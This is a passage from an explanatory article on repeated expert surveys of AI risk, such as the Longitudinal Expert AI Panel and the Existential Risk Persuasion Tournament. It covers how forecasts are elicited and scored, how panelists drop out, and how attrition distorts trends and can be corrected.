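# Keeping experts involved in repeated forecasts of AI risk

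## Repeated surveys of AI risk probabilities and how they work

In an expert survey of AI risk, researchers ask people who know artificial intelligence well how likely various harms are, and publish the answers as probabilities. Probabilities usually come from counting past cases, but an AI catastrophe has never happened, so any estimate of its likelihood has to rely on judgement. Some projects survey experts once, while others return to the same experts repeatedly and depend on their willingness to keep answering.

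Eliciting a probability means getting a person to state a degree of belief as a number. Most of the difficulty is in wording the question. Two experts may both call an AI disaster "quite possible" when one means 5% and the other means 40%, and two who both say 20% may have different disasters in mind. So researchers define the event, set a date and write down beforehand what will count. A typical question, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), is how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. For quantities, such as yearly losses to cybercrime, the Institute asks for percentiles. The expert gives a figure that the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, then does the same for 50% and 75%.

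### Why one survey is not enough

Survey answers go out of date, sometimes within weeks. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR, the organisation that makes these measurements, published a result of 3.1 hours, as the Institute noted in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

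Readers of a single survey cannot tell good forecasters from bad ones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible solution, which is to ask the same people about next year and about 2040, then give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who do well on next year. It is unknown whether skill at one-year forecasts carries over to fifteen-year ones, and Murphy and colleagues plan to study this. Studying it requires the same people to keep answering until the outcomes of the early questions are known.

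Researchers can repeat a survey of AI risk probabilities in two ways. In a panel, they question the same group of people each time, and each round of questions is called a wave. In a repeated cross-section, they draw a new sample each time. If the median probability of some harm rises from 5% to 8% between two cross-sections, the experts may have grown more worried, or a more worried set of experts may have replied, and researchers can't tell which from the medians alone. In a panel, they can compare each person's two answers.

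The Institute first repeated a question to its panel in Wave 8, in April and May 2026, nine months after originally asking it. Panelists rated where AI would stand by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by social impact, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individual ratings often changed more, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point. Cross-sectional surveys would not have shown these individual changes, which mostly cancelled out in the averages. The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so it doesn't show whether the other panelists' views changed.

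The main series of AI researcher surveys is closer to a cross-section than a panel. AI Impacts, a research group, conducted its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes it as a large survey of AI researchers about the future of AI. The organisers recruited from authors at leading AI conferences and reused their questions with slight changes, so readers can compare editions. For 2022 they also matched some respondents to their answers in the original survey, which makes a small panel within the series. Murphy and colleagues point out that the organisers reached few people outside technical AI research and paid respondents without regard to accuracy. The advantage of the design is that each researcher needs to answer only once, so nobody has to hold a group together for years.

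### One cycle of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create LEAP (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*). Murphy and colleagues call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

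A cycle starts from lists of people. The Institute wanted the experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult, and it built four lists by rule:

- **Computer scientists:** the most-cited authors in AI, with separate places for younger ones, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR.
- **Economists:** the most-cited authors on technology, growth and AI, past and present members of a standing panel of prominent US economists, and people who attended conferences on the economics of AI.
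- **Industry staff:** core contributors to the leading AI models, and technical staff at private AI companies that had raised $500 million or more.
- **Policy researchers:** staff picked at random from 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks.

The Institute added people from TIME magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI. It also asked invitees to suggest names, including two colleagues they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

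Most of the people invited never took part. Of the industry staff, 57 out of 1,640 completed at least one survey, as did 96 of 881 policy researchers and roughly one in twelve computer scientists and economists. The resulting panel, 339 experts over the first three waves, differed from the invited group in two ways that could affect its risk forecasts. About 28% of the panel had ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risk, compared with 14% of those invited, and only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18%.

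The Institute corrects for this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that raises or lowers the weight of each person's answers until the weighted group resembles the original list in age, experience, employer and a few other traits. Weighting reduced the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and barely changed the main results. This suggests that imbalances in the traits used for weighting had little effect on the results, but among people who share those traits, those with stronger views about AI may still have been more willing to join.

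Besides experts, LEAP surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are people selected for a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical forecasting contest sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The others qualified through strong results on a public forecasting site. The superforecasters serve as a comparison group that is skilled at forecasting in general and mostly without careers in AI.

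In each wave, panelists get five or six forecasting questions. Each question comes with background, past data where any exist, and the rules the Institute will use to settle it. Panelists enter a number and a written rationale for it. The Institute tells experts to expect each survey to take 30 to 40 minutes. Over the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey, measured by a timer that stopped whenever the person left the page, and experts' rationales averaged 92 words. At that pace, twelve surveys take nearly nine hours a year. The Institute pays a fixed sum per survey and offers prizes for accuracy and for good rationales.

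Once the outcome of a question is known, the Institute resolves (settles) it by rules fixed in advance. For a question about scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the Institute uses the figure reported by the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI. If Epoch stops reporting scores, the Institute will consult at least three experts from outside the panel. Where no outside data exist, the panelists estimate the true value when the question's date arrives. The panel will settle some questions by a later vote, including a scenario question whose first write-up led to a dispute over what the answers meant.

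Strict rules help everyone read a forecasting question the same way, but they can produce odd results. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released and the question covered only initial releases. A forecaster who had foreseen this kind of government action therefore got no credit for it.

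After each wave, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the medians for each group and a digest of the arguments in the rationales, so panelists can compare their numbers with everyone else's. By then the next wave is close. For example, Wave 9 ended on 10 June 2026 and Wave 10 opened on 16 June. The Institute summarises Wave 10 in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

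### Scoring a forecast

For yes-or-no events the Institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take two panelists, one who gave an event 20% and one who gave it 70%, and suppose that it happens:

- the 20% forecast scores (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64
- the 70% forecast scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09

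Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.49.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better. A panelist who believes the probability is 20% and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 5% instead, perhaps to avoid looking alarmist, raises the expected score to 0.2 × 0.9025 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.1825, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, the expected penalty for misreporting is the square of the gap between the report and the belief. The Institute uses other rules with the same property for percentiles and single best estimates.

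A single event cannot show whether a 20% forecast was right. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone is a weak test because a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose ten of twenty events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another gives 90% to ten events, of which nine happen, and 10% to the other ten, of which one happens. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has an average score of 0.09.

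### The forecasts from Wave 9

Wave 9, the panel's survey of major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public. Experts and superforecasters were then asked to assume that such an event does occur, and the median answer in both groups was a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Because that 50% is conditional, it is not the overall chance of a major harm event by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two medians puts the overall chance at about 31%, but this is only a rough estimate because the median of a product need not equal the product of the medians.

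The panelists also estimated the probability of a far larger disaster, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends. They answered under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row shows the experts' median forecasts with no scenario specified, taken from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

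| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as five times higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. That holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio of the medians is above twelve. In the rationales, forecasters at both ends of the range agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller warning events to lead to protective rules first.

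Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens can do little to test these forecasts in time to be useful. If none has happened by the end of 2030, a panelist who said 0.3% will have a squared error of 0.000009 and one who said 1% will have a squared error of 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the second panelist thought a catastrophe about three times as likely. Confidence in the catastrophe forecasts therefore has to come from the same panelists' record on questions that do get resolved, from their reasons, and from knowing who answered.

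AI models can now produce such forecasts repeatedly, without survey fatigue. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute opened a dashboard on which four leading models estimate catastrophic risks. Their median for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, compared with the experts' 2% on a similar question. According to the institute, one model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark that July. But nobody can say yet which catastrophe figure is closer to the truth, and finding out what people in the field believe still requires asking them.

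### Three ways participation fails

Participation in a panel can decline in three ways. In attrition, members leave for good. In wave nonresponse, they skip a wave and later return. In effort decline, they keep answering but put in less thought, give shorter reasons or copy their numbers from the previous wave.

Attrition damages a panel most directly, because each person who leaves takes a track record with them and can't be included in later comparisons of old and new answers. Wave nonresponse is milder if people miss waves at random, for example because of travel or a deadline. It is worse when the topic affects who answers. If an economist answers the wave on growth but skips the one on catastrophes, their forecast is missing from the median that matters most for risk. While a panel is running, its organisers can't always distinguish attrition from wave nonresponse, because a member who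 has been silent for two months may have left or may just be busy. They can count completed surveys, and in LEAP the number from experts fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

That count does not capture declines in effort. Murphy and colleagues screen for these by excluding anyone who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote rationales averaging under ten words. They require both because some panelists finish quickly after waiving questions on which they hold inside information. Over the first three waves, the rule removed two experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public. It catches only people who have nearly stopped trying. An expert who spends twenty minutes, enters last year's probability again and adds a fifteen-word sentence still passes, and their forecast counts as much in the median as that of an expert who spent an afternoon on the survey.

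## How much participation falls, and who leaves

Organisers measure losses by retention, the share of a starting group that is still answering later. The rate depends heavily on which group they choose. It is low when they count everyone they invited, because most experts never reply to the first email. Most published rates start from people who have answered at least once, so they measure only how long willing people stay.

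### Dropout in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Detailed figures on expert dropout come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. The Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. All of them were volunteers. The Institute offered places to the best qualified of the more than 500 people who expressed interest (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*).

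The tournament had four stages. In the first, participants forecast on their own. They then joined teams, read each other's forecasts and rationales, argued about them on a forum and revised their own. Superforecasters and experts argued with each other only after months of work. The organisers hoped the two groups would learn from each other and their forecasts would converge. Prizes rewarded accurate short-run forecasts, persuasive arguments and good guesses about what other participants would say.

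The tournament was a lot of work. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, according to Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Participants wrote more than five million words, or about 30,000 each. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* report (2025), LEAP's experts and superforecasters wrote a little over 600,000 words in the first three waves, which is about 1,500 each.

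Of the 169 people who started the tournament, 111 completed all four stages. Karger and colleagues put the overall loss at roughly 34% over the four months from the initial forecasts to the end. The tournament lost 19% of its superforecasters (72 of 89 finished) and 51% of its experts (39 of 80 finished). This gap of 32 percentage points has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

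In these figures, a dropout is anyone who missed a stage, so someone who left in July counts the same as someone who missed only the last stage. The researchers kept dropouts' forecasts in the analyses where they were relevant, so an expert who left early could still affect a published median, but only with the views they held before leaving.

### Retention in the Delphi study and LEAP

A Delphi study asks experts the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, the experts read the group's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

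Several features of the study may have helped retention, though Saeri and colleagues did not test their effects. The study was shorter than the XPT, and experts gave detailed ratings only for risks they knew about. The researchers also filled in each person's earlier answers in advance and listed many participants as co-authors. Filling in old answers makes the completion rate harder to interpret, because an expert could finish the last round without changing anything. Unchanged answers might reflect a settled opinion or a lack of time.

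The study lost far more experts before the first round than after it. The team emailed 826 people from its own database or recommended by other participants, and 163 (20%) took part. If these 163 finished at the same rate as everyone else, about 16 of every 100 people emailed completed the study. The remaining 109 participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks, where the researchers could not track how many people saw the invitation.

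For LEAP, the best available starting group is the 339 experts and 60 superforecasters that Murphy and colleagues describe. In Wave 2, which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, 277 experts (82% of the starting group), 58 superforecasters (97%) and 1,022 members of the public (about 73% of the public sample) answered.

The expert figure seems inconsistent with the 23% fall in completed expert surveys between the first two waves. If 277 experts were 77% of those who answered Wave 1, about 360 would have answered it, which is more than the whole panel. The Institute probably counted respondents differently for the two figures, perhaps by including late responses in only one of them. A discrepancy of 20 people matters because the true loss between two waves may be no larger.

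Over a longer period, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8. The Forecasting Research Institute does not give separate numbers for the two groups in its summary of Wave 8. Since there were only 60 superforecasters, at least 204 of the 264 were experts, so at least 60% of the expert panel answered both waves.

| Group | Period | Starting group | Remaining | Share | Average kept per step |
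|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | June–October 2022 | 89 | 72 | 81% | 93% |
| XPT experts | June–October 2022 | 80 | 39 | 49% | 79% |
| Delphi experts | September–November 2025 | 272 | 214 | 79% | 89% |
| LEAP experts and superforecasters | Mid-2025 to May 2026 | 399 | 264 | 66% | 94% |

The last column gives the constant retention rate per step, from one stage or wave to the next, that would produce the total loss. For XPT experts, the three steps give 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.49. The rows are only roughly comparable. In the XPT and the Delphi study, "remaining" means completing every round, but any of the 264 remaining LEAP panelists could have skipped all six waves between the two being compared. On the other hand, the LEAP starting group includes some people who joined after Wave 1 and so could not have answered both.

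Even with those differences, LEAP lost experts much more slowly than the XPT did. At least 60% were still answering after about nine months, while the XPT lost half its experts in four months. LEAP's smaller monthly workload is an obvious explanation, but the projects also differed in recruitment, pay and subject matter.

### How losses add up over three years

LEAP plans three years of monthly surveys, or 36 waves. If 97% of the panel stays from each wave to the next, 34% of the original members remain at the last wave (0.97^35). If 99% stay each time, 70% remain. For a panel of 339 experts, that is about 117 people compared with about 238. Organisers would hardly notice this two-percentage-point difference in retention from one month to the next.

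At LEAP's average retention of 94% per step, only about an eighth of the original panel would remain after three years. That is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that every member is equally likely to leave at every step. The members most likely to leave tend to go early, so those who remain are more committed on average and the rate of loss falls.

Suppose half of a panel's members have a 99% chance of staying from each wave to the next and the other half have a 90% chance. The panel would lose 5.5% of its members at the first step but only about 1.3% per step by Wave 36, because nearly all of the less committed half would have left and 70% of the more committed half would remain. At Wave 36 the panel would still have 36% of its original members, compared with 14% if it had kept losing 5.5% at each step.

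Large household panels show a similar pattern. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, runs AmeriSpeak, a panel of US households recruited by random sampling and invited to a survey about once a week. *The Lifecycle of a Probability Panelist* (Dutwin and Bilgen, 2021) covers the panel's first five years. New members had a "honeymoon" of about six to nine months. After that participation declined slowly, and people who had joined in 2015 took part about as often as those who had joined in 2018. The paper also reports that the biggest decline comes in the first six months. The honeymoon and the early decline can both be true if members start out very active and quickly become less so, but still answer more often than they do later.

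It is unclear how the honeymoon carries over to AI experts. If it depends on time since joining, LEAP's honeymoon would have ended between about December 2025 and March 2026, and the losses up to Wave 8 would include the worst of the decline. If it depends on the number of surveys, much of the decline could still be ahead. A household that receives one survey a week gets 26 to 39 in six to nine months, while LEAP panelists will not reach 26 until their third year. LEAP surveys take 44 minutes each, so they may also tire experts sooner than AmeriSpeak surveys tire households.

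A panel's size can also stay the same while its original members leave. Dutwin and Bilgen multiply the number of members by their participation rate to get the number of "effective" panelists, so 300 members who each answer 80% of surveys count as 240. AmeriSpeak recruits new members every year, which makes up for the falling participation of earlier members. But new members have no answers from earlier waves to compare with their current ones. The Institute can therefore follow changes of mind since Wave 1 only among LEAP panelists who answered both that wave and the latest one, however many people respond in total.

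### Who leaves

Practised forecasters stayed longer than subject experts in both the XPT and LEAP, partly because of how each group is selected. People who give up early on a forecasting contest never qualify as superforecasters, but organisers choose experts for their publications and jobs, which show little about whether they will enjoy answering forecasting questions for months.

The experts more plausibly left because the tournament came on top of demanding jobs in the field than because they cared less about the subject. In a survey of XPT participants, 44% of experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters. The organisers seem to have drawn a similar lesson, since *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) lists among its practical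 lessons how to keep "busy professionals in a demanding multi-month marathon". Superforecasters stayed longer but were about as accurate as experts on 38 short-run questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Knowing which experts leave would be more useful than knowing how many do. The 41 who dropped out of the XPT may have been more worried about AI than the 39 who stayed, less worried, or about the same. Evaluators for The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of working papers, asked in 2024 whether the researchers had properly considered attrition bias, the error that arises when leavers differ from stayers. The 2025 journal version covers attrition in a short footnote that gives the number of finishers in each group. Karger and colleagues could compare leavers with stayers using data they already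 have, because everyone who dropped out had given an initial forecast.

One reader of the XPT results suggested that joining a forecasting tournament is a stranger thing to do for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who join and stay may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity. If so, their median estimate of the risk would be higher than the field's. This is a conjecture, which the same reader proposed testing by measuring participants' personalities.

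Background information may be of little help in predicting who will leave. Dutwin and Bilgen tried to predict which AmeriSpeak members would become less active, and demographic traits explained less than 5% of the variation. Models that added consumer, voting and financial records did little better. One model flagged 9,863 people as likely to participate very little, and 46% of them did, compared with 43% of everyone it was applied to. The researchers welcomed this because it suggests that the panel does not lose some kinds of people much faster than others. For a panel of experts, it makes a strongly skewed loss by age or education less likely, but organisers would also struggle to tell from a CV who needs encouragement. However, household panels have far more members than LEAP and are less likely to include people whose employers could forbid them to take part.

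Some attrition in long-running studies happens because researchers lose track of participants. NIMLAS (2026), a University of Michigan network for research on longitudinal studies, notes that this is most common among people who move often, are homeless or enter a nursing home, and it treats keeping contact details up to date as a separate type of retention strategy. This is less of a problem for expert panels, because professors and think-tank staff usually have public web pages and a monthly survey will quickly reveal a dead email address. Industry researchers who change companies may be harder to find, and may also have to ask their new employer for permission to continue.

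### What participants say about staying and leaving

Several XPT participants later explained in online discussions why they had kept going or lost interest. One wrote that the tournament had been a drag at times, but stayed because they had promised to take part, believed the world needs more forecasting, and wanted the money, which was paid both for good performance and for continuing.

Another participant did less than intended and blamed the effort and a steady loss of motivation. Everything took longer than expected, and one initial forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes. Teammates usually took more than a week to reply, by which time the participant had forgotten the details and had to rely on notes. Many of the teammates' notes seemed hastily written. The team had about a dozen members, mostly with anonymous usernames, and the participant never felt connected to them. The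 participant thought that teams of three to five would have been more engaging, and that experts should answer only the questions in their own field.

A third participant thought that effort had declined by the time the superforecasters and experts began to argue with each other. They had been working for months by then, and the organisers no longer required forum posts as they had in the first team stage. McCluskey similarly thought that the discussions, which lasted nearly three months, produced most of their value in the first couple of weeks and were spread too thinly over the 59 questions.

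Some participants described poor work by people who were still taking part. One estimated that only about a third of the team joined in the discussions. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One forecaster entered a number below 100 when asked how many humans will ever live in the future. Organisers could catch some of these answers automatically, for instance by checking that each person's probabilities never fall as the deadline gets later.

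None of these accounts establishes why people left. They come from a handful of volunteers, some of whom said they took part as superforecasters, and most of the experts who dropped out have not publicly explained why. People also tend to give reasons that reflect well on them, so "I had promised" may be overreported and "I wanted the prize" underreported. The dropout figures are more reliable, but they only show which group left more often. Superforecasters and experts differed in forecasting experience, workload and ties to the subject, and the figures cannot separate the effects of these differences. To isolate a cause, organisers would have to vary one feature at random, such as team size or the number of questions, and compare how many people stay.

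Anonymity would be a good feature to test, because it may make experts more willing to change their minds but less likely to stay involved. In the XPT, participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. Karger and colleagues suggest in the 2025 version of their paper that this may have been a mistake, since people find it easier to change their minds in private. They recommend that a future tournament encourage anonymous forecasts in all four stages. But the participant in the team of usernames found the tournament unrewarding partly because of the anonymity. LEAP panelists answer individually, so they can change their minds without embarrassment, but they have no teammates who would notice if they stopped.

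## How a changing panel distorts the trend, and how to correct for it

Suppose 100 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Fifty say 10% and fifty say 1%, so the mean and median are both 5.5%. Before the next wave, 20 of the people who said 10% leave, and so do 5 of those who said 1%. The other 75 repeat their answers. The mean falls to 4.6% and the median to 1%. Readers comparing the two waves would conclude that experts had become much less worried, although nobody changed their mind. This is a composition effect, a change in the group's mean or median caused by a change in who answered.

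If 5 of the worried experts and 20 of the unworried ones had left instead, the mean would have risen to 6.4% and the median to 10%. The panel keeps 75% of its members in both cases, so readers can't tell from the retention rate whether the trend is distorted, or in which direction.

For a mean, the size of the effect is easy to calculate:

composition effect = share who left × (mean of those who stayed − mean of those who left)

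In the example this is 0.25 × (4.6 − 8.2), or −0.9 percentage points. Losing half the panel at random produces no composition effect on average, but losing a tenth can produce a sizeable one if that tenth held extreme views. Medians are less predictable, because they barely move when most answers lie close together in the middle but can jump when opinion splits into camps.

LEAP's organisers could run this calculation now. The experts who answered Wave 8 had rated AI's impact at 7.86 on average in Wave 1. If the Wave 1 average for all experts was close to that, those who stayed began with much the same views as those who didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 8 does not include this comparison.

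### Composition effects in economic surveys

Economists have run panels of forecasters for decades and have measured these effects. The best-studied panel is the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey that began in 1968 and has been run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1990. In February 2008 the bank announced a much weaker outlook "according to 50 forecasters", with expected growth for the current quarter down from 2.2% to 0.7%. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, found that 42 of the 50 had also answered the previous survey, while 8 were new and 6 of the previous 48 had left. These changes in the panel probably explain little of so large a fall, but readers of the announcement could not check.

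Turnover is greater over longer periods. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 34 forecasters answered each quarter. A year after any given quarter, about nine of them were missing and about ten others answered. A comparison across one year therefore involved 43 or 44 people, of whom only 25 had answered both times.

Turnover does more harm when differences between forecasters last. Engelberg and colleagues found that they do last, and that differences in confidence last longest. The survey asks people to spread probability over ranges of inflation, which yields a central forecast and a measure of each person's uncertainty. The correlation between a forecaster's central forecasts was 0.48 one year apart and 0.11 four years apart. For uncertainty, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.55. When a cautious forecaster replaces a confident one, the panel can therefore look more uncertain for years.

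The researchers then calculated each year's change in two ways, once from everyone who answered and once from only those who answered both times. The results were almost identical for the central inflation forecast, but for uncertainty, one sometimes rose while the other fell. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, the people who answered both times had become more certain about inflation, while the full group appeared to have become less certain.

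Changes in membership may distort the trend more in AI panels than in panels of inflation forecasters, because AI experts disagree much more. Inflation forecasters often agree closely (in early 2004, nearly all of them expected inflation between 1% and 2%), so replacing a few of them hardly moves the central forecast. In LEAP's first three waves, a quarter of experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 10% or less of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected 50% or more. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

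### Matched panels

Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters, for example by drawing an arrow from each person's old answer to their new one. Doing this for the surveys before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they found that nearly everyone had lowered their growth forecast, but some had become more certain and others less. For readers who want a single number, Engelberg and colleagues suggest a matched panel, which includes only the people who answered both waves.

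LEAP's comparison of Wave 1 with Wave 8 uses a matched panel of this kind. The same experts answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the 0.20 rise in their average rating. The share of matched experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Across the whole panel, the average chance experts gave that AI would reach at least the level of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040 also rose, from 32% when the Institute first asked to 35% in Wave 8. The Institute may have weighted the two figures differently, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

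In the example at the start of this section, a matched panel of 75 people would show a mean of 4.6% in both waves. The trend is correct, since nobody changed their mind, but the level is too low, since the original panel's mean was 5.5%. Organisers who publish a matched trend should take the level from another source.

The trend can also be wrong for the panel as a whole if people leave because their views have changed. An expert who becomes alarmed by AI progress may give up surveys to work on safety full time, and one who decides that AI is overhyped may lose interest in forecasting it. Neither change would appear in the matched results.

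Matched panels also shrink with each wave that organisers add. In 2004 the Philadelphia Fed's staff considered a special panel of forecasters who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, and found that there were none. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) reports the same problem in the European Central Bank's survey, where 103 people forecast between 1999 and 2019 and none took part continuously. Excluding everyone who had missed more than four surveys in a row left 18 people, and even they had missed some surveys. Organisers can keep more forecasters by matching only neighbouring waves and adding up the changes, but each change then describes a slightly different group.

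Organisers have to know who gave which answer. In the Duke/CFO survey of company finance chiefs, responses are anonymous even to the people running it, so nobody can match a person's answers across rounds. Expert panels that promise anonymity need to hide names from other panelists and readers while keeping a private identifier for each person.

### Reweighting to the invited population

Reweighting addresses the level of the panel's forecasts. For example, the Institute's raking raised the share of top-lab staff from 8% to 16%, close to their 18% share of the people it invited.

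Weighting answers to correct for a changing panel gives a few people a lot of influence. To raise lab staff from 8% to 18% of the panel, the organisers must count each lab employee's answer about 2.25 times. In a panel of 300, 24 lab employees would then count as 54, and one employee with unusual views would move the result more than twice as much as before.

Weighting removes a bias only if, among people with the same weighted traits, those who answer and those who don't have the same views on average. Suppose that 20 of the 100 experts in the example work at AI labs, and that half the experts are worried, both inside and outside the labs. If the same 25 people leave, including 4 worried experts and 1 unworried one from the labs, 15 of the remaining 75 experts work at labs, which is still 20%. Weighting by employer therefore changes nothing, and the mean stays at 4.6%. This understates the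 panel's original level of concern because people left according to their views, not their employer.

Experts with particular views could be staying away from LEAP without anyone noticing. Murphy and colleagues found that forecasts differed little between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, so most of the experts' disagreement lies within those groups. Reweighting the groups will therefore barely change the results, whether or not such experts have stayed away. Weighting left LEAP's main findings unchanged, but that is weak evidence against bias.

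That check also covered only the first three waves, which dealt with AI progress, science and adoption. Ties to effective altruism may affect forecasts of catastrophe much more. If panelists with such ties gave a 10% chance on average and everyone else gave 2%, cutting their share from 28% to 14%, the share among invitees, would lower the mean from 4.2% to 3.1%. The Institute should repeat the check for the catastrophe questions in Wave 9.

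Organisers can correct better for people who joined and later left, because they have those people's Wave 1 answers and can use them as a weighting trait. In the example, each remaining worried expert would get a weight of 50/30, or 1.67, and each unworried one 50/45, or 1.11, which restores the mean to 5.5%. This assumes that leavers changed their minds as much as stayers who started with similar views. It can't correct for invitees who never answered. To learn about them, organisers could send a random sample of them one short question about risk and keep following up for replies.

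### Recruiting replacements

Recruiting new members keeps up the numbers but does not necessarily restore the original balance of opinion. Suppose the organisers in the example recruit 25 new experts, split evenly between the two camps like the original panel. The mean rises only from 4.6% to about 4.8%, and the median stays at 1%, because most of the people who left were worried. Restoring the balance would take 20 worried recruits and 5 unworried ones, but choosing recruits by their opinions would let the organisers determine the result.

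New members can also shift the trend. The Philadelphia Fed recruits when its panel gets small, partly by writing to forecasters listed in professional directories. In early 2007 it reported that new panelists expected lower inflation than returning ones, and that this had helped lower the published long-term forecast. Engelberg and colleagues mention this as one of the few times the bank raised the issue.

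Organisers can limit the distortion by publishing newcomers' first-wave answers separately. They can also ask newcomers the main repeated questions as soon as they join, so that each newcomer has a baseline for later comparisons.

### Filling gaps with estimates

Another approach, called imputation, is to estimate what absent experts would have said. The simplest version reuses their last answers. In the example this gives the right mean, 5.5%, because nobody changed their mind, but it fails when opinions change. Suppose that alarming news leads all 100 experts, including the 25 who have left, to double their estimates. The true mean is then 11%, but the 75 who answer average 9.2%. Adding the old answers of the 25 who left lowers the average to about 9%, which is slightly worse than leaving them out. The organisers would do better to assume that the absent experts also doubled their estimates,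 but they have no way to confirm this.

Economists have tried more elaborate ways of filling in missing forecasts. The researchers who cut the European survey to 18 forecasters ranked them by past accuracy, divided them into five groups and filled each gap with the average forecast of the person's group. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, treated each person's forecasts as a slowly changing view plus noise, and statistically estimated that view when the person was absent. In simulations this did modestly better than a plain average of whoever had answered, but on 14 real economic series the plain average did better.

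A newer method is in Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*. It keeps a place in the statistical model for every forecaster, present or not:

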